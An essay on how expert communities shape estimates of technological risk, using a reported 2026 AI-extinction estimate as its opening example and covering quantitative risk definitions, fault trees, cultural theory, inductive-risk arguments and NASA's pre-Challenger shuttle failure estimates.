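# Expert estimates of technological risk: how communities shape them, and what quantitative and interpretive assessment can each do

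## What a risk estimate is and what "socially constructed" could mean

A risk estimate is a statement of how likely a specified harm is and how large it would be. For an old technology, analysts can often calculate the likelihood from records, such as insurers' counts of car crashes. A new technology has no such record, and its worst accident may happen once or never, so the estimate depends on experts' judgement or on a model that experts built. Engineers, philosophers and sociologists have argued for decades about how much such an estimate depends on the technology and how much on the people making the estimate.

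Many people came across an estimate of this kind in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. The Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his personal view and not a company figure. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's figures had no basis in science. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious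 might really happen.

So the same 10% could be a forecast, a report of how confident somebody feels, or a warning in the form of a number. The standard for judging it wrong depends on which of these it is.

### Three questions

The engineering definition of risk is a good place to begin, because it shows how much a single percentage leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers with a list in which each row holds a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole list:

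R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Many textbooks use a shorter formula, probability multiplied by consequences. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives this formula and presents Kaplan and Garrick's version as more general. Kaplan and Garrick thought the product misleading. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both equal one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to rank the scenarios by severity and calculate, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much. For a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel, for example, they reported a chance of about 12 in a million that at least one person would receive the smallest radiation dose on their scale. The chance that a thousand or more people would each receive a thousand times that dose was about 2.6 in a million.

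An extinction estimate like Hubinger's is not very detailed by this standard. It specifies the damage as everyone's death and attaches a probability, but it combines all the ways that could happen into a single scenario.

Kaplan and Garrick also responded to critics of reactor studies, who had complained that no list of scenarios is complete and that the worrying scenarios are the ones nobody thought of. They proposed adding a row labelled "other" to the list, with its own probability.

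### Frequency and degree of belief

The word "probability" can mean a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin. A degree of belief measures a person's state of knowledge, and it can apply to an event that will happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" only for degrees of belief and used frequencies to define the scale. In their example, a blindfolded person draws from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence that person has in drawing number 632 or lower. Giving a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow then means having the same confidence that it will win.

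The two ideas also work together. An analyst who does not know a frequency φ can spread belief over its possible values, as a curve p(φ), and the probability of the event on the next trial is then the average of φ under that curve, ∫ φ p(φ) dφ. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of several thousand tosses, while a second has either two heads or two tails and the bettor has no idea which. A sensible bettor gives 50% to heads on both. With the first coin the doubt is almost all aleatory, meaning that it comes from randomness in the thing itself, and further study will not remove it. With the second it is all epistemic, a lack of knowledge, and one look at the coin would end it. (Kaplan and Garrick drew the distinction without using these two terms.)

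Hubinger's 10% has to be a degree of belief, since nobody has a run of comparable decades to count, but the two layers still matter. Someone who holds it might think that one in ten imagined reruns of the coming decade would end in disaster, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that AI is so hard to control that nearly every rerun would. Both views give 10%, but research would be far more useful in the second case.

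If probability is a state of knowledge, risk depends on who is assessing it. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this but said that risk is not arbitrary. Their example was a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. To him, reaching in was safe, but to anyone who knew about the snake it was very risky. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they also held that two rational people with the same total evidence must arrive at the same risk. By this standard, if two groups have the same evidence but reach different numbers, something other than the evidence has influenced at least one of the estimates.

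In practice "the same total evidence" is hard to arrange. Kaplan and Garrick's own example was the frequency of turbine trips, or sudden shutdowns, at a particular power plant. The analyst starts from general knowledge of turbines and from experience at similar plants, which together give a prior curve p(φ), and then updates it on the plant's own record E by Bayes' theorem:

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

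The formula itself involves no judgment, but applying the word "similar" involves a good deal, because someone has to decide which plants belong in the reference class, the set of past cases from which the analyst infers the frequency. This choice soon stops mattering if the plant has a long record, but it can determine the estimate if the plant has none.

### Where the numbers in a model come from

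Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident with a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works back to the component failures that could cause it. The branches join at logical gates. At an AND gate, all the failures below must occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. At an OR gate, any one failure is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts a small correction for overlap.

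A hypothetical cooling system has two pumps, either of which can cool the system alone, and one power supply that both need. Each pump fails once in 100 demands and the power supply once in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Adding 0.001 for the power supply gives about 0.0011, or roughly one cooling failure in 900 demands.

That multiplication assumed that the pumps fail independently, but they may not, since they could share a maintenance crew or a bad batch of seals. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, the answer rises to about 0.0021, nearly double. If the proportion is one in a hundred, the answer is about 0.0012. Double failures are rare, so the plant may have no records from which to estimate this proportion. The analyst can then use expert elicitation, which means asking several specialists,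 by a set procedure, for a best value and a range, and combining their answers. Kaplan and Garrick wanted the final result to reflect the uncertainty about such inputs. They had in mind the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an assessment of American nuclear plants that relied on fault trees and on event trees, which trace forwards from an initial mishap to its possible outcomes.

The arithmetic of a fault tree is mechanical, then, but its shape is a judgement and so are some of its inputs.

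### When there is no sound probability to give

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, thinks regulators rely on risk estimation in situations where it does not apply. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), he sorts situations by how well people can characterise the possible outcomes and how well they can assign probabilities to them.

Stirling uses "risk" in a narrow sense, for cases where people can pin down both the outcomes and their probabilities, such as turbine trips in a fleet with decades of logs. Under uncertainty, the outcomes are clear, but nothing firm supports a single set of probabilities. For a reactor design that nobody has yet run, engineers know what a core melt is but have no operating record of how often the design would suffer one. Ambiguity concerns the outcomes themselves, and it can persist after the event. Two people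 may agree on everything that a genetically modified crop did to a farming district and still disagree about whether fewer wild plants, or dependence on one seed company, counts as harm. Under ignorance, people can pin down neither outcomes nor probabilities. Stirling cites the depletion of the ozone layer, which a risk assessment could not have included because the mechanism itself came as a surprise.

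He offers these as an aid to thought, not as a classification, and says that the four usually occur together. They do in the AI case. Extinction is a clear enough outcome, but no record supports a probability for it, and there may be many routes to it that nobody has imagined. The outcome also becomes ambiguous when the wording shifts from "extinction" to "catastrophe".

Kaplan and Garrick would resist the idea that probability can't be used where records run out. When data are short, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Stirling answers by quoting the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who said that probabilities "do not exist", and applies the remark to the harder conditions. But it supports Stirling less than he supposes, because de Finetti denied that any probabilities exist outside the mind, whether for dice or reactors, and thought a person could hold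 a degree of belief about anything.

Stirling is more convincing when he says that a single aggregated figure implies more knowledge than anyone has. The "other" row tends to support him. Kaplan and Garrick explain how to estimate its frequency from all the years in which nothing outside the list has happened, but they do not explain how to estimate its damage, which is most of what we want to know about a catastrophe. Some formal methods, such as Belief and Plausibility, give a lower and an upper number instead of a single one.

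### Three claims in one phrase

People who call a risk estimate "socially constructed" may mean at least three different things, and they need different evidence for each.

The mildest claim is that communities choose which harms to count. Kaplan and Garrick's scheme already requires this choice, since damage can have several dimensions and someone must pick them. A study of the nuclear fuel train that counts only radiation doses leaves out the fall in house prices along the line. Stirling adds that weighing one kind of harm against another and setting the level of protection both require value judgements. To check the claim, a researcher can compare the harms that different agencies list for the same technology, or redo an assessment with another list and see whether the ranking of options changes. The claim is hard to deny in general, and it doesn't imply that the numbers are wrong, because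 a count of doses can be accurate whether or not doses were the right thing to count.

Social shaping is the bolder claim that, with the same evidence, the number itself would have been different if the community had followed other rules or weighted its members' judgements differently. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* describes one way this could happen: risk calculations can yield very different answers under different assumptions, and interested parties have a reason to pick the assumptions that suit them. Stirling likewise reports that equally authoritative studies of energy, chemicals and genetic modification can reach radically different results.

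Estimates that vary with group membership or rank would suggest social shaping. A difference alone doesn't prove it, because two teams can also disagree when one misreads a log or when the evidence leaves room for both answers. An experimenter can test for social shaping by giving matched groups the same file and changing only who speaks first or who holds the senior title. Agreement between teams is weak evidence against social shaping, since a rule they all share would push all their estimates in the same direction.

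Another claim is that no fact could make the number right or wrong. This is very hard to defend for frequencies, because the pumps in a working plant fail at some rate whatever anyone believes. It is harder to dismiss for one-off events, and Kaplan and Garrick remarked that "absolute risk", on examination, always turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk. But they still held that an estimate can be wrong given its author's evidence, even when there is no frequency to compare it with. Anyone who wants to conclude that any number is as good as another has to argue that evidence doesn't determine the number even roughly, and that argument is mainly philosophical.

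If the events to which a group of forecasters gives 10% happen about one time in ten, the world is evidently constraining their numbers. Nobody can run that check on extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade does badly on that test, because a decade without extinction would not refute it, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to check the estimate. This is a serious reason to give the figure less weight, but it does not show that there is no fact for the figure to be right about, because a claim can be true or false even if nobody can test it.

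A risk estimate can depend on the community that produces it and still be more or less accurate. Suppose two inspection teams measure the same crack in a pressure vessel, and one reports a longer crack because its manual requires rounding up. The rounding rule affects the reported length but not the actual length. Aven's *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* distinguishes risk as a concept built on events, consequences and uncertainties from risk as a modelled quantity and from the descriptions of risk that analysts give. A community can shape every part of the model and the description without affecting whether the event occurs. The charge that rank or habit distorts an estimate makes sense only if there is a true frequency, or at least a better reading of the evidence, to compare the estimate with.

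Because of the same gap, some critics' arguments do not refute the claim that estimates are socially shaped. Kuntz (2012), in *The postmodern assault on science*, argues against the idea that all truths are equal. Even if he is right, senior engineers might still be pulling their colleagues' estimates towards their own.

### Interpretive methods

To find out what a community takes a risk to be, and why, researchers use interpretive methods, chiefly interviews, field observation and close reading of documents. Counting and modelling are poorly suited to these questions. Interpretive researchers tend to treat knowledge as something people do together rather than a stock of information they hold. *Uncertainty in and around biophysical modelling* extends this view to not-knowing, which it treats as more than a gap in knowledge because it can itself give people grounds to act.

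*Risk Communication as Government Agency Organizational Practice* reports interviews with agency staff. Several respondents had such a vague grasp of risk that the interviewers decided not to press them on uncertainty, but eight people raised it anyway. One distinguished uncertainty about whether a substance causes cancer at all from uncertainty about how to draw conclusions, and both from statistical error. Another doubt was about how people actually use chemicals at home or at work, rather than about toxicology. A questionnaire that asked only for probabilities would have collected a number from each of these people and missed these doubts. But eight interviewees cannot show how common such doubts are among officials, and their answers cannot show whether their agency's risk figures were accurate.

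## The theoretical arguments for social shaping and the realist replies

Four well-known arguments are meant to show that even careful analysts cannot keep social influence out of risk assessment. Each starts from a premise that most engineers would accept. Some critics reply as realists, holding that a danger exists whatever anyone thinks of it. Others accept most of an argument but dispute how widely it applies.

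### Which dangers a society attends to

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built the cultural theory of risk on the fact that people live with far more dangers than they can keep in mind. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), they argued that people have to act as if they understood the risks they face, even though nobody is aware of most dangers most of the time and so nobody can calculate the total precisely. Every society therefore has to select the dangers it will guard against.

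Their next premise was that the size of a danger does not explain why people select it. According to a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books, they described a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern. They explained the selection by blame. If the members of a group believe that an activity endangers everyone, they can condemn the people who engage in it, which helps to hold the group together. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that the way people organise themselves determines which dangers they notice, because different groups need different dangers for this purpose. A voluntary protest group cannot stop its members from leaving, but a threat of global, irreversible damage from a corrupt outside world gives them a reason to stay. Members of a hierarchical organisation worry more about whatever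 might upset its structure.

Douglas classified forms of organisation on two scales. "Group" is how much people depend on one another, and "grid" is how far rank, sex, age or office fixes what each may do. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* applies these scales to pollution. Egalitarians with strong group ties see commerce as a source of injustice, so they readily believe industry is dangerous. Individualists like commerce and expect that admitting the danger would bring restrictions, so they doubt the danger. Hierarchists doubt it too, because they hear talk of danger as criticism of the people in charge.

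The reviewer objected that industrial pollutants really do make people ill, whereas the danger feared by the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, was imaginary. The Hima believed that anyone who drank milk too soon after eating vegetables would contaminate the cows, and the rule kept them apart from the farmers around them. The reviewer also mentioned a gas plant on an island in the Thames. A British government report of 1978 had put the chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand per year, and the reviewer asked whether anyone needs sociology to explain fear of that. This example is less convincing than it seems, because the figure was itself an expert estimate. But the general objection is sound, since people can notice a danger because it suits their group and still be right about how large it is.

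Surveys have given cultural theory only weak support. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) gave 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, a questionnaire by Wildavsky's student Karl Dake that measures hierarchical, individualist and egalitarian outlooks. They also rated 36 social problems and 51 technological and environmental risks. On average, the three outlooks together accounted for 9.3% of the variance in concern about the problems and only 3.4% of the variance in the risk ratings. Once Sjöberg allowed for trust, general discontent and each person's tendency to rate everything highly, the outlooks added less than one percentage point to the explained variance in the risk ratings. He thought the most likely explanation was that the theory is simply wrong. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris tried Dake's questionnaire on a representative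 sample of 1,022 people in France and found that the outlooks explained at most 6% of the variance.

Even the 9.3% may be too high, because Dake's egalitarian scale includes the statement that racial injustice is a very serious problem, and racial injustice was also one of the 36 problems people rated. Part of the match therefore comes from asking about the same thing twice. On the other hand, poor measurement could hide a real effect. Kahan points out that Dake's scales often lack internal consistency and that the same person can score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, in which case the theory makes no definite prediction. But Sjöberg had calculated that correcting for unreliable scales would raise the typical figure only from about 5% to 7%.

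The surveys may have tested the wrong thing. Stephen Rayner, another cultural theorist, suggested that outlooks belong to institutions and that people adopt them only while they occupy a role there. A questionnaire that measures fixed personal outlooks would miss this. Kahan thinks Douglas and Wildavsky meant lasting groups of people, but he proposes testing Rayner's idea by moving people at random between institutions and seeing whether their perceptions of risk change. He knew of nobody who had tried this. Sjöberg also reports an exception to the weak results. Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter had studied elite groups ranging from military leaders to liberal media figures, and two ideological scales explained more than 40% of the variance in how risky they thought nuclear power was. But that analysis left out nuclear scientists, and the Fresno and French surveys didn't ask for experts'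 probabilities, so these studies are poor evidence for or against the social shaping of expert estimates.

In *Divining Risk*, Spivey (2025) makes a version of the selection argument about AI, claiming that talk of extinction has brought AI companies attention and money and distracted people from present harms such as surveillance. That may be true, but the fact that companies gain from a forecast does not show that it is too high.

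### Assumptions about people inside the calculation

The danger of a pesticide or a reactor depends partly on how people handle it, so engineers cannot estimate that danger without making assumptions about people's conduct. The British sociologist Brian Wynne has argued that experts often leave these assumptions unstated. In his account, assessors seldom have good data on conduct, so they assume that people follow the rules. Those who do the work may know that the rules are impossible to follow, in which case the estimate applies to conditions that don't exist.

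In a British dispute around 1980 over the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, for example, the government's advisers judged it safe if people used it as recommended. The farm workers' union replied that workers often had no proper protective clothing and could not choose the weather they sprayed in. The advisers could have been right about the toxicology and still have underestimated the risk to farm workers. Wynne found a similar gap between official assumptions and local practice in his study of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident. Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and law, has made a related argument by comparing countries whose regulators drew different conclusions from much the same science.

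Wynne described a case with higher stakes in an interview with Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), *Strife of Brian*. In the early 1980s he worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, which had published a large and influential study, *Energy in a Finite World*. The study's models had hundreds of parameters. By Wynne's account, its message was that the world had to build a nuclear power station every two days for fifty years. Bill Keepin, who had worked in the energy group, found that he could get the models' outputs from their inputs with a pocket calculator. The simulation in between added nothing to the results, and nobody had validated the inputs.

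This is Wynne's recollection from about thirty years later, but he and Keepin published their analysis in *Nature* in 1984. Wynne also says that Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who had backed the energy study, sent their paper to colleagues for review and then said he could find nothing wrong with it. If the analysis is right, the study's case for nuclear power came entirely from the choice of inputs. Wynne remarks that the result suited the institute's funders, but that doesn't show that they influenced the choice, since modellers can pick unsupported inputs for other reasons, such as habit.

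A realist can reply that researchers should count how many farm workers wear gloves and use that number in the assessment instead of the assumption. Wynne would probably not object, since he told Antonsen and Nilsen that hostile critics had misread his field as anti-realist, and he described the work on the energy models as straightforward science that corrected a collective mistake. But if a technology is not yet in use, researchers cannot observe how people use it, and the assessor still has to rely on assumptions.

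### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists make ethical judgements in the course of doing science, and not only when they choose a topic or let a prejudice slip in. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, however good the data, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

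Rudner compared testing a drug for a lethal quantity of poison with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. A little arithmetic shows why the two need different standards. Let p be the probability that a batch is safe, A the loss from accepting a bad batch and B the loss from rejecting a good one. Accepting has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × A is less than p × B, which means when

p > A / (A + B)

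If shipping bad buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, the manufacturer should accept any batch that is more than 80% likely to be good. If shipping a poisonous drug is 9,999 times as bad as discarding a sound one, the manufacturer should ship only batches that are more than 99.99% likely to be sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had required before accepting the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had consciously faced the problem in this form at all.

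In practice scientists often follow a convention instead of weighing the consequences. In statistics the usual convention is the 5% significance level, at which a researcher testing for an effect that doesn't exist will wrongly report finding it about one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook whose author admitted that the common levels had become established without any rigid theoretical justification. Such a community rule directly affects findings, because a field that uses 1% will raise fewer false alarms than one that uses 5% but miss more real dangers in the same data.

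Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor considering inoculating a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet considering inoculating a pet monkey. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them, and applying the stricter standard to both would be too strict for the monkey. If the scientist gives both the same probability, each can weigh it against what is at stake.

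Rudner had anticipated this reply three years earlier. He wrote that to determine that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that it is p, so it requires the same value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. But he acknowledged that his position needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which he did not have, and that it did not resemble real science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He counted Rudner's objection among the most serious of these difficulties and allowed that they "may be fatal".

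Jeffrey seems to be right on the narrow point. Someone can be 80% confident that the ice on a lake will hold without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. But a published risk figure is more than a state of confidence, because analysts build it from many smaller decisions. In most of these they accept a claim, for example that two power plants are similar enough to share a failure rate, and move on.

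In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas challenges the idea that values can be kept out of the justification of scientific claims. In her best-known example, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to the pollutant dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancers makes dioxin look more dangerous and needless regulation more likely, while leaving them out makes too little regulation more likely. An official who receives only the final count cannot undo the choice. Douglas doesn't think this allows people to believe what they like, because in her view values may help settle how much evidence is enough but are not themselves evidence.

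A strict follower of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists for a probability on each slide. That might work for rat livers, but it would be impractical in an assessment with thousands of such steps. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some of the criticism of Rudner but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because they have to communicate results in a particular form. For example, an adviser who must choose between "likely" and "very likely" may have a degree of confidence that matches neither, and then has to consider which way of misleading people would be worse. Wavell objected that Rudner's reasoning covers only hypotheses accepted for practical purposes, not those accepted to advance knowledge. This objection doesn't apply to risk assessment, because its purpose is practical.

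### Who should check the assessment

If assessments contain value judgements and guesses about conduct, it matters who gets to question them. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued that specialists should not always do this alone. In what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, researchers solve puzzles by methods they all accept, and their colleagues can judge the results well. Funtowicz and Ravetz called science "post-normal" when facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent. No accepted method can settle questions of this kind, and a specialist's training covers only part of what matters to the outcome. They therefore wanted an "extended peer community", including people affected by the decision, to review the work. These people could bring evidence of their own, such as local knowledge.

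The danger of a catastrophe from a new technology meets all four conditions, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have made a similar case for opening up the study of human extinction. But the argument for wider review needs another premise, because a larger and more varied group may also be unable to settle a question that specialists cannot. Wider review could make a decision fairer, or reveal a false assumption about how people use a machine, without making the estimated probability of an accident more accurate.

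In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked how far participation in technical decisions should widen. They agreed that formal credentials are a poor guide to who knows what, and they counted Wynne's sheep farmers as experts without certificates. But they insisted that expertise is real and that people gain it through experience. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work competently with those who do it but not to do it oneself. Most citizens have neither in most fields, and Collins and Evans held that this should limit citizens' role on technical questions but not their rights on the political question of what to do.

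Wynne and Jasanoff both objected that somebody must first decide what the technical question is. The objection is fair, but much of the distinction still holds. Local residents have as good a claim as any engineer to say whether an assessment of a chemical plant should include the loss of their fishing, but not to say how often a valve sticks, unless they have worked with the valves. Collins and Evans face a harder problem, because their account ties expertise to experience and nobody has experience of a catastrophe that has never happened. The people consulted about one are experts in a related subject, such as building the technology or forecasting elections, and it isn't obvious how much of that expertise applies.

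### Real dangers and fallible estimates

Wynne, Rudner and Heather Douglas can all accept that dangers exist independently of anyone's opinion. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck went further and wrote that risks and perceptions of risk are one and the same. Scott Campbell and Greg Currie, in *Against Beck* (2006), replied that Beck confuses a danger with people's awareness of it. People can be at risk without suspecting it, or frightened when there is nothing to fear. On their view, unlike Kaplan and Garrick's, the man with a rattlesnake in his mailbox was at risk whatever he believed.

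In a 1998 paper, *Metatheoretical Foundations for Post-Normal Risk*, the American sociologist Eugene Rosa defended realism by defining risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Such situations exist whether or not anybody has described them. In his account, we know them best where we can point to the harm and it happens repeatedly, as with car crashes. Where we can do neither, judgement and the society around the person judging have more influence. Someone can therefore accept Rosa's realism and still distrust every existing estimate of the chance of human extinction.

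In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher who has written at length on nuclear risk, argued against both the experts who thought assessment could be free of values and the relativism she saw in Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky. Assessors have to make value judgements when they fill gaps in data or extrapolate from high doses to low ones, but some of these judgements are better than others because they survive criticism and lead to better predictions. She recommended that governments commission several assessments based on different assumptions and let the affected public criticise them. If serious uncertainty remained, she would rather protect the public from a harmful technology than protect industry from needless regulation.

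This position is the most convincing because it explains how the two liver counts can both involve values while one is still closer to the truth. But when a catastrophe has never happened, assessors have to rely almost entirely on criticism to test their estimates, and the result may depend on which critics they take seriously.

### How far the arguments reach

If Douglas and Wildavsky are right, communities choose which harms to count, but this implies nothing about the probability of any particular accident. Funtowicz and Ravetz give a reason to include more people in that choice. Their proposal is relevant to social shaping only if outside reviewers would change the probability estimates as well as the list of harms.

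Wynne's and Rudner's arguments do support social shaping. The same toxicology gives a different risk if the assumption about gloves changes, and the same slides give a different count if the standard for cancer changes. Both arguments show that an estimate can change, but not how much it changes in a typical case. If two schools of pathologists differ by a tenth in their counts while the extrapolation from rats to humans is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, the social influence is real but hardly worth worrying about. It would be far more serious if the proportions were reversed.

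None of the four arguments supports the claim that no fact could make an estimate right or wrong, and two of them would fail if that claim were true. Rudner asks scientists to weigh the consequences of being mistaken, which makes no sense unless they can be mistaken. Wynne objected that the advisers who assessed the weedkiller were wrong about how farm workers behaved.

An expert's standing among colleagues plays almost no part in these arguments. Only observation can show whether a senior colleague's opinion pulls other people's estimates towards it, whether that makes them worse, and whether groups with different rules reach different figures for the same hazard. Rudner said that he was analysing what scientific method requires, and that what scientists actually do "cannot be settled from the armchair". He left that to the sociology and psychology of science, which were still undeveloped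 in 1953.

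## Histories and field studies of expert communities

Sociologists and historians have followed a few expert communities closely enough to see how their rules affected particular estimates. The best-documented case is NASA's space shuttle. Studies of climate scientists and of researchers who work on catastrophic risk from AI describe rules that may have affected estimates in other ways.

### The shuttle's failure rate

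On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters had let hot gas through. The physicist Richard Feynman recorded estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that if the managers' figure were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

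Estimates for a single component, the main engine, varied just as widely. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, the managers they reported to said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own rough calculation from the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, that meant one surprise in 500 engine flights, not counting known faults that were still unfixed.

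IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the low figures to a legal requirement. NASA planned to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered spacecraft, from a shuttle, and the government required an estimate of the chance of a catastrophic accident. The contractor J. H. Wiggins noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing the contract decided to assume a lower failure rate for the shuttle's boosters because the records included motors 10 to 20 years old. It chose 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 analysts at Teledyne, working for the Air Force, found no quantitative justification for these figures and concluded from similar records that the rate was around 1 in 100.

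NASA's own 1985 analysis put the risk even lower. Its worksheet rated each type of failure by level, and a fracture of the booster case or its joints was rated "remote", which a separate table equated with 1 in 100,000. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House committee that the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He seems to have used the target as the estimate.

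The committee's reasoning had some basis, since newer rockets do fail less often. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for mature designs and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. But he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time.

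NASA had little data of its own to set against these guesses, partly because of a decision made during the Apollo programme. According to Haggai Cohen, a former deputy chief engineer, a General Electric study at the time put the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that the number could do harm if it became public, and ended the work. The agency then relied on lists of possible failures and on engineering judgement. It kept no record of how long shuttle components had been running, so it later lacked the statistics to calculate the risk. GAO, the congressional auditor, noted that the National Research Council told NASA after the accident to use more quantitative methods.

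NASA later estimated how risky its earlier shuttle flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied a probabilistic model based on 30 years of flights to the shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. The estimated risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after accidents had exposed its causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. A 2011 newspaper report, quoted on the space-history site collectSPACE, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, so either it was lucky or the later model is somewhat too pessimistic.

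Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much of this risk anyone could have known about. They removed from the model what engineers had learned from the two shuttle accidents, and concluded that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown. If the true risk was 1 in 10, a careful analyst would have said about 1 in 50. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was half of that, while the managers' 1 in 100,000 was lower by a factor of 2,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that another NASA official later gave the agency's estimate before the accident as 1 in 10,000, which would still have been too low by a factor of 200. Shared ignorance can't explain gaps this large, because the 1 in 50 figure already allows for it.

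### How damage became acceptable

NASA decided whether to launch through a Flight Readiness Review before every flight, not by using these probabilities. At the review, project staff presented known problems and their reasons for accepting them. The O-rings came up repeatedly. Their designers had not expected them to erode at all, but on one flight hot gas burned a third of the way through a ring's radius. Officials said there was a safety factor of three, because in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that if an ordinary load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has already failed.

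He found the same drift in the rules for the engines' turbine blades. NASA seems to have started by requiring two sample engines to run without failure for twice the period it wanted to certify. After inspectors found cracks at 1,375 seconds, NASA made that the limit. Later some people argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

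The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident in 1986 as a likely case of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains why she changed her mind. She worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. The presidential commission had accused managers of breaking NASA's rules, so she closely examined the three most controversial violations. In the thirteenth month, she discovered that the managers had complied with the rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake, and called the process behind it the normalization of deviance.

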